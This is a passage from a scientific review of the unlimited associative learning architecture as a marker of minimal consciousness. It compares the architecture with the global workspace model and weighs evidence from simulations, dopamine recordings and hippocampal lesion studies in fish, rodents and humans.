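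Researchers use "trace" for two things. An eligibility trace marks a connection as recently used, so that a later reward can still change it. With only an eligibility trace, the animal learns that the whirr is good but expects nothing during the silence. A stimulus trace is a fading copy of the stimulus, which the animal can base its expectations on while it waits.

Animals also learn when to expect the outcome. A rabbit that has learned that a tone precedes a puff of air closes its inner eyelid just before the puff, so its expectation has to rise while the trace of the tone falls. This is possible if the animal learns a separate weight for each range of trace heights, since the height roughly indicates how much time has passed. The weight would be low at 0.8 and high at 0.33.

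Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues (2020), in *From Eye-blinks to State Construction*, tested this idea in simulations. A signal preceded an outcome by 10, 20 or 30 steps on average, while ten irrelevant stimuli came and went. Two methods that turned decaying traces into features of this sort predicted the outcome well at all three delays. A method that registered only the stimuli currently present predicted almost nothing between the signal and the outcome.

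Bronfman and colleagues attribute trace conditioning to signals that circulate between levels of a hierarchy. Brains may work this way, particularly over long gaps. But a trace could be as simple as a chemical that lingers at a connection, so learning across a gap isn't enough to show that an animal has re-entrant connections.

### Food that loses its worth

The animal has learned that the ball predicts food, and V for the ball is 1. It then eats its fill somewhere else. When the ball next appears, V is still 1, because the rule can lower V only after the animal has gone for the ball again and found the food less rewarding than predicted. If food is worth 0.1 to a sated animal, V falls to 0.55 after one such trial and to 0.33 after two. When the animal gets hungry again, V is too low and has to be relearned.

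In the 2016 account, the body's state affects reinforcement only by changing λ, the reward when it arrives. It doesn't change V, the prediction made beforehand, so this effect isn't enough for the quick revaluation that Birch and colleagues include in their definition.

The animal needs to store what follows the ball instead of how good the ball is. It can then work out the value when it needs it:

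value now = probability of the outcome × current usefulness of the outcome

Suppose food follows the ball nine times out of ten. If food has a usefulness of 1 to the hungry animal, the ball is worth 0.9. When the animal is sated and the food's usefulness drops to 0.1, the ball is worth 0.09. If the food has made the animal ill and now has a usefulness of −1, the ball is worth −0.9, and the animal should avoid it. None of these changes requires another trial with the ball.

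The same calculation works for places or objects with several outcomes. A spot where the animal finds food with a probability of 0.6 and water with a probability of 0.3 is worth 0.6 when the animal is only hungry and 0.3 when it is only thirsty. A single stored number couldn't do this, because it combines the two outcomes. Reinforcement-learning researchers call methods that rely on stored values model-free and methods that calculate value from predicted outcomes model-based. The model here consists of only a few probabilities and a reading of the body's needs.

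### Putting the tasks together

Each task alone needs far less than five integrating units with two-way connections between them. But the simple solutions to the individual tasks don't combine automatically, because they store different things.

The light gained value by leading to the ball, but the temporal-difference rule stored that value as a number that contains no information about food. If the animal eats its fill, it can work out that the ball is now worth little, but the light keeps its old value. To revalue both, the animal has to know that the light leads to the ball and that the ball leads to food, and follow that chain.

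Traces and compounds interfere with each other in a similar way. Suppose the light flashes at step 0 and the whirr sounds at step 3. At step 5 both traces are still active, at 0.33 and 0.64, so a conjunction unit that reads them would respond as if the light and the whirr had occurred at the same time. The animal therefore has to form the compound first and then keep a trace of it.

Rafiee and colleagues measured how much harder the combination is. Their trace patterning task used eight stimuli, and any of eight particular patterns led to the outcome after a delay. The methods based on separate traces did poorly at every delay, although they had bridged every gap when there was only one signal to remember. Recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network at the next step, can in principle handle both parts. They made accurate predictions with an average delay of 10 steps,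 but none did so at 20 or 30. Feeding traces into the recurrent networks improved them, though by less than in the task without patterns. The results show that combining two abilities can be hard even when each is easy alone, but they aren't evidence of a limit on larger networks, because these were small and learned on every time step.

Later researchers have kept the task as a benchmark. The version in *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks* (2023) activates three of six features at a time, giving 20 possible patterns, and has delays of 24 to 36 steps. *SSCC TD* presents a temporal-difference model with added conjunction units, which is another way to cover both time and compounds.

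In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2025) built a recurrent network of 64 neurons modeled on a common type of cell in the mammalian cortex. Each neuron has one compartment that receives the unconditioned stimulus, such as food, and a second that receives the conditioned stimulus and signals from the rest of the network. Learning adjusts the connections to the second compartment until its input alone makes the neuron fire as it would for food. A surprise signal, based on how strongly the network expected the food, controls the speed of learning.

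The representations are mixed, meaning that each neuron responds to several stimuli and many associations share the same neurons. The network learned 16 associations in 500 trials, or about 31 trials each. Because associations share neurons, learning one partly undoes others. The number of trials needed grew with the number of associations to the power of 1.7, so twice as many associations took more than three times as many trials. The model reproduced blocking, overexpectation, extinction and learning across a gap, among other effects, without retuning for each experiment.

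The model still uses several networks. A separate memory network, which Vafidis and Rangel trained beforehand, holds the stimulus during a gap. When two stimuli compete, each has its own network, and the model adds their expectations. As the negative patterning example showed, a model that only adds can't learn that A and B each bring food but the pair doesn't. Second-order conditioning would also fail as the equations stand, because a ball without food counts as a disappointment and triggers unlearning.

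Devaluation looks more promising, although Vafidis and Rangel don't report a test of it. After training, the ball makes the network respond as if that particular food had arrived, so the response indicates which food to expect. A later stage could weigh that outcome by the animal's current needs. Vafidis and Rangel leave such model-based strategies to future work.

A small program could nevertheless pass all five tasks at once if its designer knew which stimuli mattered. Suppose the light and the whirr together lead to the ball with a probability of 0.8, and the ball leads to food with a probability of 0.9. One conjunction unit, a trace, the two probabilities and a measure of hunger would be enough. The pair would be worth 0.72 to a hungry animal and 0.07 to a sated one, and the light alone would be worth nothing. This program doesn't send sensory predictions downward or broadcast information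 to many systems.

But the designer has done the hardest part by choosing the conjunction. An animal has to find out which features of a new pattern belong together, and then use the result in every later step. It also has to recognise the pattern when it looks slightly different next time. A unit that responds to exactly one conjunction provides neither categorisation nor generalisation, which Jablonka and Ginsburg count among the benefits of UAL.

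The case for the architecture therefore depends on an animal doing all these things together, with compounds that neither evolution nor an experimenter has prepared it for. Separate demonstrations of the five features, each with different stimuli, support it only weakly, since a different small mechanism could produce each one. A better experiment would use one new compound throughout. The animal would learn, across a gap, that the compound predicts something its parts don't, and would then use it to learn about another new compound. Finally, the experimenter would devalue the food and test whether the animal's interest in both compounds dropped before it had met either again.

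## The simplified architecture and the global workspace

In 2021, Birch and colleagues published a much simpler diagram of the architecture as part of their reply to a group of critics, who had objected that the eight capacities on the consciousness list were almost unrelated. The diagram has a central association unit surrounded by four specialised units, for sensory information, movement, memory and value, with two-way connections between the units. It doesn't show that each unit contains several levels of processing and its own local mechanisms for memory and reinforcement.

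These are the five units of the 2016 circuit, but the association unit has a larger role. Information from the other four units comes together there in the 2021 version, and Birch and colleagues compare it to a "minimal global workspace", whereas in 2016 the associations themselves formed outside it. The simplification also removed the time steps, the efference copy and the error formula, so readers can't use the new diagram to trace what happens when an animal learns that a ball means food.

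### The workspace model of 1998

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in the late 1980s. He proposed that many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or locating objects, work in parallel. In Dehaene's (2026) summary, only one coalition of processors at a time sends its output to the workspace, a limited-capacity system that broadcasts the information to all the other processors. According to the theory, a person is conscious of a face when information about it reaches the workspace and becomes available for memory, speech and movement.

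Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, turned this idea into a network of simulated neurons. In their theory, the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections across many areas of the cortex. Five kinds of processor connect to it, handling perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Only one pattern of workspace activity can exist at a time, because the other workspace neurons are inhibited.

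Signals from the workspace back to the processors control which information gets in. In the simulation, they do this by multiplying a unit's other input:

activity = sigmoid(other input × gain)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gain is 1 when the workspace sends no signal, falls towards 0 when the workspace suppresses the unit, and rises towards 2 when the workspace amplifies it.

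Dehaene and colleagues tested the network on the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word such as "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink colour. This is hard because reading the word is the stronger habit. The network had four units for words, four for ink colours and four for the names it could give, with stronger connections from words to names than from colours to names. It could name a plain colour, or read a word despite the ink, without using the workspace.

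When the task changed to naming the ink colour, the network made errors at first. Each error brought a negative reward, which weakened the connections between active workspace neurons and broke up their pattern of activity. New patterns appeared, partly at random, until one produced correct answers, after roughly 5 to 50 trials. In this pattern, the workspace amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word. With practice, the direct connections from colours to names grew stronger and the workspace became inactive.

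### Comparing the parts

Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, compare the two theories and conclude that their architectures correspond closely. The table shows the 1998 model alongside the simplified UAL architecture.

| Part | Workspace model | UAL architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Long-range neurons spread across the cortex | An association unit, with no commitment to a type of neuron or a brain region |
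| Perception | Circuits for the present state of the world | A sensory unit that combines features |
| Movement | A hierarchy from abstract plans to gestures, including speech in humans | A motor unit, with speech and rational planning optional |
| Memory | Access to past percepts and events | A store of compound patterns |
| Value | Circuits that evaluate the workspace's contents and help keep or replace them | A unit that evaluates stimuli and actions |
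| Attention | Separate attention circuits | Selection within the other units |
| Signals from the centre | Amplify or suppress processors | May also carry predictions |

The difference Birch and colleagues stress is attention. They see no need for attention networks separate from those for perception, memory and evaluation, and think that selection happens throughout the architecture. Zacks and Jablonka describe a mechanism in which activity in one network inhibits competing networks, so that the most salient signal is selected. They allow that human consciousness may need dedicated attention networks, but argue that minimal consciousness doesn't. Birch and colleagues were less definite in the 2020 paper, where they listed "attentional networks" as the mechanism for selective attention.

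Both theories hold that consciousness involves selection. Selective attention is on the UAL list, and *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), a later statement of the workspace theory, counts attention as a prerequisite of consciousness. The 1998 simulation narrows the difference further, because it has no attention processor. Its workspace neurons amplify the ink colour and suppress the word, helped by a general vigilance signal that rises after errors. The simulation is tiny, but it shows that a network can select between competing inputs without a dedicated attention unit.

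If injury to one brain region impaired selection in vision, hearing and memory but left basic perception and recall intact, that would suggest a dedicated network. Such evidence from people wouldn't settle the question for minimal consciousness, however, because Zacks and Jablonka already allow for these networks in humans. Settling it would require evidence from animals such as fish or insects.

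Workspace theorists often add that the workspace broadcasts to systems for verbal report and rational planning. Birch and colleagues treat both as optional, present in many adult humans but absent in infants and most animals with a workspace. Otherwise, they argue, workspace theorists would have to hold that report and planning are necessary for conscious experience. They also point out that neither appears in the 1998 diagram. According to that paper's text, links to motor and language circuits do make the workspace's contents reportable, in words or gestures. But it describes the speech areas as part of the human version, which allows for a workspace without them. Birch and colleagues also quote Dehaene's 2014 remark that he wouldn't be surprised if all mammals, and probably many birds and fish, had a similar workspace.

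They apply the same reasoning to inner speech, mental imagery and social cognition. They argue that if all of these were removed from human consciousness, some version of the UAL architecture would remain and would still be sufficient for experience. There is evidence that consciousness can survive the loss of some of these abilities individually. People who lost language to aphasia, for example, have later described being conscious without it. But this doesn't show that consciousness would survive losing all of the abilities at once. Nor does it show how simple the remaining units could become before experience disappeared, a problem the philosophers Masciari and Carruthers raised in their commentary.

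### The 2025 version

Jablonka and Ginsburg's November 2025 diagram has the same units, but they describe its centre differently. They write that the sensory, motor, memory and value units "come together to construct" the association unit in a common neural space. This suggests that the centre arises from the interaction of the other four and need not be a separate fifth part. Zacks and Jablonka propose that in early vertebrates the memory unit was also the workspace's hub. Such a centre is harder to find by studying injuries, because damage to it could look like damage to one of the other units.

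The 2025 version also adds an information bottleneck that Jablonka and Ginsburg call a bowtie, a network with many components at its input and output and far fewer in between. Connecting each of 1,000 sensory signals directly to each of 1,000 output units would take a million connections. Routing the signals through ten intermediate units would take only 20,000, but those ten units can't pass on everything, so they have to keep what matters and drop the rest. Jablonka and Ginsburg call this distillation.

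A narrow middle can be compatible with unlimited learning, since thirty on-off units could represent the billion patterns in the earlier example.

The 2021 diagram showed no limit on capacity, so the bottleneck brings the architecture closer to the workspace model. But the two limits differ, because in the 1998 model one workspace pattern excludes all others, whereas a bowtie could pass on a compressed mixture of several objects. A bowtie also isn't enough to identify consciousness, since according to Jablonka and Ginsburg bowties occur in all signalling networks and probably at several levels of the brain. They propose that conscious awareness requires a final distillation, but they don't say how narrow this last bottleneck must be or how to recognise it.

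They connect the bottleneck to what they call "categorizing sensory states", a term older than the architecture. In 2007, Ginsburg and Jablonka used it in *The Transition to Experiencing* for global sensory states formed from the memory traces left by learning. They argued that these states came to act as internal evaluators that reinforce new behaviour. In the 2025 account, the states are the changing, map-like representations that underlie experience. Current input updates them, and the brain categorises and selects them according to their past and present effects. If an animal has learned about the ball, such a state would presumably represent the ball as black, round and leading to food.

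Thirst illustrates how a representation of the body can differ from the body's actual condition. Jablonka and Ginsburg cite the physiologist Derek Denton's point that a thirsty animal feels relief many minutes before its salt balance recovers. This early relief lets an antelope leave a water hole surrounded by predators sooner. A value unit that measured only the blood would keep the antelope drinking. The example therefore goes beyond the 2016 value unit, which set values by how far the body was from balance. But a simple signal from the mouth and throat could also stop the drinking, so early relief alone isn't evidence of a global state.

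### A workspace with learning added?

In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues said their model differed from the workspace model because it specified how the units were coupled, including the order in which they acted. The simplified diagram leaves out that order. Zacks and Jablonka still credit the UAL model with specifying the direction and timing of signals, but only the detailed diagrams from 2016 and 2019 show these. As a wiring diagram, the simplified architecture is close to a workspace without separate attention circuits.

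The simplified architecture and the global workspace differ less in learning than they first appear to. Zacks and Jablonka write in their comparison that the workspace theory does not comment on learning processes, but the 1998 workspace network learns the Stroop task from reward. *Apophatic science*, a paper on what computer models can explain about consciousness, similarly describes the workspace as combining input with reward and vigilance signals and learning without explicit rules. The network can also hold information during a delay, because signals circulating between the processors and the workspace keep each other active.

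This is still far from UAL. Each word and colour has its own unit from the start, so the network never has to form a new compound. The reward is always +1 or −1, regardless of bodily needs, and nothing the network has learned can act as a reward for further learning. Adding these abilities would require much of what the UAL theorists assign to the sensory, memory and value units, so "a workspace with learning added" is a fair description only if the addition is large.

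The proposal is more distinctive as a theory of why workspaces evolved and how to recognise them. The workspace theory is difficult to apply to an octopus because it grew out of research on humans and refers to areas of the mammalian cortex. Zacks and Jablonka instead offer a behavioural criterion: if an animal can perform UAL, its units are integrated enough for minimal consciousness. They also argue that the benefits of UAL drove the evolution of the minimal workspace.

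Either theory could therefore be wrong while the other was right. If an animal performed UAL without a common space where information was brought together, the claim that UAL needs this architecture would be wrong, but the workspace theory could still be right about humans. If people had experiences that never reached the workspace, the workspace theory would be wrong, but the UAL theorists could accept that result as long as people could also perform UAL on the stimuli they experienced in this way.

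### Is predictive coding required?

Accounts of UAL differ on whether the hierarchical coding behind it must be predictive. Bronfman and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it must, and Jablonka (2018) repeated this in lecture slides. Birch and colleagues made predictive coding optional in 2021, but Zacks and Jablonka called it critical in 2023, and Jablonka and Ginsburg called it "mandatory" in 2025. The optional version may have been a compromise, since the 2021 paper is the only one of these with Birch as an author, and its three authors say in it that they don't agree on everything.

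The 2025 argument is better than the one from 2016, which relied on reward prediction error. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that when there are too many possibilities to search, an animal can't update its knowledge effectively from incoming signals alone. It needs expectations that narrow the search and that it can revise. This is plausible, but expectations don't have to travel down a hierarchy to be useful. Experience can also change the connections in a one-way network so that it favours some interpretations over others.

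Requiring predictive coding makes the architecture more specific and easier to refute. An animal that passed a full test of UAL but whose brain sent no sensory predictions downwards would be a counterexample. If predictive coding is optional, such an animal would not count against the architecture, but finding downward predictions in other animals would give it little support.

A test would also have to distinguish predictions from the amplifying signals of the workspace model, since both travel downwards. One way is to leave out a stimulus that the animal expects. A prediction should then produce an error. Under the 1998 formula, a workspace signal would have no effect on a unit without other input, because it only multiplies that input. If any influence of higher levels on lower ones counts as predictive coding, the requirement rules out very little.

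### Necessary or only sufficient?

Under the 2016 claim, each of the listed capacities was necessary for consciousness, so a person who lost one, such as selective attention, but still had experiences would have been a counterexample. Since 2020, the claim has been only that the capacities are jointly sufficient, so such a case no longer counts against the theory. This change also means that the theory can no longer be used to rule out consciousness in any animal. In 2021, Birch and colleagues rejected a proposal to rule out animals that lack internal maps of the world and their own bodies. They wanted to stay neutral on such questions to make agreement on their positive claims more likely.

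Sufficiency is hard to test directly. A counterexample would be a living creature with all eight capacities and no experience, but only people can report whether they experience anything. The practical tests therefore concern particular stimuli. Birch and colleagues predict that people with blindsight can't perform UAL on stimuli in the blind part of their visual field, even though they can respond to some of them without consciously seeing them. Birch and colleagues also predict that whatever brain activity marks conscious perception will mark stimuli available for UAL. Positive results would support the link between UAL and consciousness, but wouldn't show that the brain has a central association unit.

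The architecture can still be tested because its proponents kept a different claim, that UAL requires all eight capacities in some basic form. An animal that performed UAL without one of them would refute this claim. For the test to work, though, the proponents would have to say in advance what is too basic to count.

In 2025, Jablonka and Ginsburg came close to restoring the stronger claim about consciousness. They still call the capacities jointly sufficient. But they reply to the view that a feeling-based evaluative system with a sense of self is enough for consciousness by saying that even this requires the whole set of abilities behind UAL. They also write that before UAL evolved, the world contained no integrated patterns that could be felt or perceived. If so, consciousness could not have evolved without the UAL architecture, and good evidence of experience in an animal whose ancestors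 never had that architecture would count against their theory.

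## How vertebrate brains are said to realise the architecture

Vertebrates offer the most detailed test of whether the architecture describes real brains. Bronfman and colleagues matched its functions to brain structures in a table covering vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs. Zacks and Jablonka later made a more specific proposal about early jawed vertebrates, including where the association unit is located.

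| Function | Vertebrate structures in the 2016 table | Early jawed fishes, according to Zacks and Jablonka |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensory features | Cortex, superior and inferior colliculi, cerebellum | Midbrain tectum for every sense except smell, forebrain for smell |
| Movement and body position | Superior colliculus, cerebellum | Lower brainstem and midbrain, adjusted by the cerebellum, tectum, hypothalamus and small parts of the forebrain |
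| Value | Cortex, cingulate cortex, basal ganglia, amygdala, reticular formation, substantia nigra, thalamus, periaqueductal gray, hypothalamus, mammillary bodies, pituitary | Dopamine and serotonin centres in the brainstem, hypothalamus, amygdala, basal ganglia |
| Memory for compounds | Cortex, cingulate cortex, hippocampus, basal ganglia, fornix, mammillary bodies, cerebellum | Hippocampal region |
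| Association | No separate entry | Hippocampal region |

The 2016 column names 16 structures, and six of them appear in more than one row, with the cortex and the cerebellum each appearing in three. Eleven of the 16 count as part of the value system. Bronfman and colleagues put the sensory, motor and association units under a single heading, so their table doesn't show where the association unit is.

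Bronfman and colleagues allow several functions to share the same neural tissue, so overlap isn't a fault in itself, but it limits what the table can confirm. A mapping like this fails only if some function has no structure to perform it, and almost any animal with a large brain will have a structure to enter in each row. The mapping does separate vertebrates from flatworms and nematodes, in which Bronfman and colleagues found no evidence of such structures. It can't show that the units are distinct or that they have the connections in the 2016 figure, because it lists only locations.

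A stricter mapping would use smaller regions and predict what an animal could no longer learn after losing each one. "Cortex" is too broad for this because it includes both the areas that first process vision and the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps an animal keep track of the rewards it can expect.

### One region for memory and association

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each half of the mammalian brain, and mammals need it to form memories of events. Zacks and Jablonka argue that its counterpart in early vertebrates also served as the main hub of the global workspace, where information from the other units came together. The memory unit and the association unit would then have been the same structure.

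Zacks and Jablonka start their argument from the routes that signals take through a fish's brain. Signals from sight, hearing, touch and the lateral line, which detects movements of the water, come together in the tectum, the roof of the midbrain. From there, they pass through a relay region to the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Smell signals go straight to the pallium. The two routes meet in the hippocampal region, which also receives signals about value from the hypothalamus and the amygdala. Its output eventually reaches the regions that control movement, in many fishes by converging on a small area first. According to Zacks and Jablonka, most of what the pallium processes has to pass through the hippocampal region to affect behaviour directly, so this region could also be the workspace's bottleneck.

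The region's wiring suits both jobs. Many of its neurons connect back to one another, which could allow a fragment of a past event to reactivate the rest. Only a few of its neurons are active at any moment. Zacks and Jablonka also quote anatomists who found that this circuit in an electric fish resembles both the hippocampus and the cortex of mammals, and who suggested that a single network may perform the functions of both.

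All this makes it plausible that the region was a hub, but there is little direct evidence. Zacks and Jablonka reconstruct the early brain from living fishes, and for many species on the oldest branches they found no detailed anatomy or lesion studies. They also knew of no attempt to detect ignition in fish. Ignition is a sudden, widespread burst of activity that workspace theorists treat as a sign of conscious processing. Zacks and Jablonka expect fish to show it because the mammalian hippocampus does something similar when it completes a stored pattern.

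The location is also uncertain. *Spatial Cognition in Teleost Fish* places the hippocampal region of these fishes in the side part of the pallium. But *Lateral and medial telencephalic pallium lesions* reports that damage there made goldfish worse at only one of two navigation tasks, while damage to the middle part made them worse at both. This result is a reason not to assign memory to one region, though it doesn't refute Zacks and Jablonka, who accept that the workspace extended beyond its hub.

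Zacks and Jablonka propose that the two jobs separated in mammals and birds. In mammals, much sensory processing moved from the tectum to the growing neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. The neocortex became the workspace, and the hippocampus specialised in storing memories quickly. Mammals also developed elaborate loops between the thalamus and the neocortex, which some theorists consider essential for consciousness. Zacks and Jablonka think minimal consciousness does not require these loops, and they point out that smell signals can reach the mammalian cortex without passing through the thalamus. Birds have no neocortex and evolved similar abilities by a different route.

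A separate memory could send its contents to the workspace when nothing like them was in front of the animal. Zacks and Jablonka see this as the beginning of a new kind of experience, in which an animal remembers or imagines something instead of only perceiving it.

The separation would explain why people with severe damage to both hippocampi remain conscious, but it also means that studying such people can't test the hypothesis. Zacks and Jablonka suggest experiments on fish instead. Researchers could cut either the connections from the tectum to the hippocampal region or the connections back, while leaving the links to movement intact. Either cut should impair complex learning but spare limited learning. Because smell bypasses the tectum, some fish might also lose the ability to learn complex sights and sounds but still learn complex odours.

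If the hypothesis is right, early vertebrates had four units instead of five, because the memory and association units were the same. The 2016 requirement for a "distinct" memory would then have to mean distinct from the sensory, motor and value units.

### Dopamine and the value unit

The evidence for a value unit is much more direct. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) argued that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal errors in the prediction of reward. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the monkey experiments followed this pattern. In *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, Hollerman and Schultz (1998) recorded from two groups of midbrain neurons while monkeys learned to associate pictures with a liquid reward,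 and found similar responses in both.

Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, tested the idea more precisely. They made the dopamine neurons of mice respond to light so that they could identify the cells they recorded. In one experiment, thirsty mice received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of water, sometimes after an odour that signalled when the water would come. The odour reduced the response of the 40 identified neurons by about 3.2 spikes per second, whatever the amount of water. The neurons therefore seem to subtract the expected reward from the actual one, as the formula λ − V requires.

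In a second experiment, three odours predicted water with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent. If the reward counts as 1, the formula predicts that the response to water would be 10, 50 or 90 per cent smaller than the response to completely unexpected water. In the 31 neurons that Eshel and colleagues identified, it was about 8, 54 and 80 per cent smaller. The odours themselves produced responses of 0.1, 2.2 and 5.4 spikes per second. The temporal-difference rule predicts this order, though not the exact proportions.

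Some neurons responded much more strongly than others, but their responses to different amounts of water followed the same curve. Eshel and colleagues multiplied this curve by a single number for each neuron, and the scaled curve accounted for an average of 84 per cent of the variation in a neuron's responses. Such a uniform signal suits a unit that has to influence many other parts of the brain.

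The dopamine signal also causes learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons, rats learned about the added cue even though they already expected the reward.

Later findings fit the architecture less neatly. Dopamine neurons differ depending on where they send signals, and the match with reward prediction error is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the basal ganglia. Even there, dopamine signals more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, before either was linked to reward. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region tracked errors in predicting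 the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward.

Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that dopamine neurons in rats also fire more when a reward changes flavour. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes a dopamine signal in another part of the basal ganglia in mice that reinforces past actions whether or not they were rewarded. This signal couldn't support learning from reward by itself, but it helped stabilise associations between sounds and actions once the reward signal was also present.

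Vertebrates clearly have a system that evaluates rewards, but a dopamine signal is not enough to identify it, because the signal might reflect an unexpected stimulus or action instead. One of the complications favours the architecture, however. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when a particular reward loses its value, the dopamine response to it drops immediately, which the simplest temporal-difference model can't explain. Dopamine neurons seem to receive up-to-date information about what a reward is worth to the animal, which quick revaluation requires.

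### Completing a pattern, predicting an image

For the memory unit, Bronfman and colleagues rely on a brain-imaging experiment in which 24 people learned short sequences. An abstract image appeared, the person pressed a left or right button, and a second image followed. For some of the first images, each button led to a particular second image 95 per cent of the time. After two training sessions, the participants did the task in a scanner, where the screen sometimes went blank after they pressed the button.

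The researchers trained a computer program to recognise patterns of brain activity. On the blank trials, the program could identify which whole sequence the person was in the middle of from activity in the hippocampus, and which image should have come next from activity in the early visual cortex. Neither region carried the other's information. Both effects disappeared for images where the button didn't predict what came next. The program recognised the missing image more reliably on trials where it also identified the sequence correctly, and people with a stronger effect in one region tended to have a stronger effect in the other (correlation 0.60).

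The architecture requires this division of labour, in which a memory unit completes a stored pattern and a sensory unit receives the prediction. The blank screen also helps distinguish predictions from the amplifying signals of the 1998 workspace model. But the correlation doesn't show which region influenced the other. *Hippocampal-neocortical interactions sharpen over time for predictive actions*, a follow-up, calls the earlier evidence for a link "suggestive".

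*Communication of perceptual predictions from the hippocampus to the deep layers* (Warrington, Graedel and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger scanner, which can distinguish layers of cortex, to test which way signals travel between the hippocampus and the cortex. Thirty people heard tones that indicated which of two shapes to expect, and on a quarter of the trials no shape appeared. The researchers focused on the parahippocampal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus. Its outer layers send signals to the hippocampus, and its deep layers receive signals from it. Information about the missing shape in the hippocampus rose and fell with that in the deep and middle layers, but not with that in the outer layers. This suggests that the hippocampus was sending predictions to the cortex.

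Unexpectedly, the activity pattern for a missing shape was weakly and negatively correlated with the pattern for the same shape when it appeared (about −0.14 in one part of the hippocampus and −0.07 in the parahippocampal cortex). Warrington and colleagues suggest that the signal might be either a prediction that inhibits the expected input or an error caused by the missing shape. If errors travel only upwards, as in the 2016 figure, the layers involved support the first explanation over the second.

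The visual cortex may also make some predictions without the hippocampus. In the study *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, people learned a sequence of locations. During a later task, traces of the sequence persisted in the hippocampus but not in the primary visual cortex, which suggests that the cortex wasn't simply repeating signals from the hippocampus.

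*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* provides more direct evidence. It reports that some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to illusory contours, which are edges that a viewer perceives although the image doesn't contain them. Activating these neurons with light caused the surrounding network to complete the pattern without any visual input. A sensory region can therefore complete some patterns by itself, so pattern completion is not enough to identify a dedicated memory unit. The hippocampus's representation of whole sequences of images and actions is stronger evidence for such a unit.

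### What damage to the hippocampus impairs

Imaging can't show whether an animal needs a region to learn, so researchers also study the effects of brain damage. The best-established result is that hippocampal lesions impair trace conditioning. *From attention to memory along the dorsal-ventral axis* describes this impairment as reproducible across many procedures, though most of them used unpleasant outcomes. The same animals can usually still learn if the signal lasts until the outcome arrives. The effect of a lesion also depends on whether it comes before or after training, as *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* shows in a table of studies on rats, rabbits and humans.

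Fish show the same difference. *Spatial Cognition in Teleost Fish* describes an experiment in which goldfish had to avoid a mild shock after a light. Damage to the hippocampal region severely impaired them when there was a gap between light and shock, but not when the two overlapped. Rodríguez-Expósito, Gómez and colleagues likewise conclude in *Goldfish hippocampal pallium is essential to associate temporally discontiguous events* that goldfish need this region to link events separated in time. The similarity between goldfish and mammals suggests that the region had this role in their common ancestor, as Zacks and Jablonka's hypothesis requires.

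*Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* describes an experiment in which Bangasser and colleagues presented the signal, waited, and then presented it again together with the outcome. Rats with hippocampal lesions could learn under these conditions, so the delay itself was not the obstacle. Bangasser and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus binds events that never occur at the same time.

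Learning about actions doesn't follow this pattern. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, rats with hippocampal lesions were better than other rats at learning an action whose reward came after a delay. A possible reason is that a healthy hippocampus links the reward to the surroundings, and this association competes with the one between action and reward. The definition of UAL treats learning across a gap as one ability, whether the animal learns about a stimulus or an action. These results suggest that the two kinds of learning depend on the hippocampus in different ways.

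Hippocampal damage affects other abilities on the UAL list. Bronfman and colleagues cite experiments in which vertebrates needed the hippocampus to learn to distinguish compounds from their parts. The evidence is less consistent for compounds that don't involve places, although people with damage to both hippocampi have had difficulty with both kinds. They could still learn some combinations, so other regions must contribute.

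*The hippocampus is critical for value-based decisions guided by dissociative inference* reports that simple conditioning doesn't require the hippocampus, but that animals with hippocampal lesions have trouble connecting two stimuli that have each appeared with a third. Sotelo‐Parrilla, Quintero and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal Pallium Lesion Impairs Transitive Inference in Goldfish*, found that goldfish with damage to the hippocampal region also have trouble combining separate pieces of learning to reach a conclusion. Both tasks require the animal to build on associations it already has, though neither is second-order conditioning.

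Damage to one component can impair several kinds of complex learning and leave simple conditioning intact. The architecture predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that the hippocampus links things the animal experiences separately. Damaging it would then impair any task that needs such links, whether or not the brain has a central association unit. The studies also used different animals and tasks, so they don't show that the abilities would fail together in the same individual.

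*Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the units depend on one another. Rats smelled an odour and then went to one of two wells for a sugary drink. The researchers sometimes changed the size or timing of the rewards without warning. They recorded dopamine neurons in five rats without lesions and in nine with damage to about half of the hippocampus on the same side as the electrodes.

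In the rats without lesions, 13 of 44 reward-responsive neurons changed their firing significantly as the rats got used to a better reward, and 7 did so when an expected reward stopped coming. In the rats with hippocampal damage, the numbers were 5 and 2 out of 66. The damage didn't affect the rats' choices, probably because the other side of the brain was intact.

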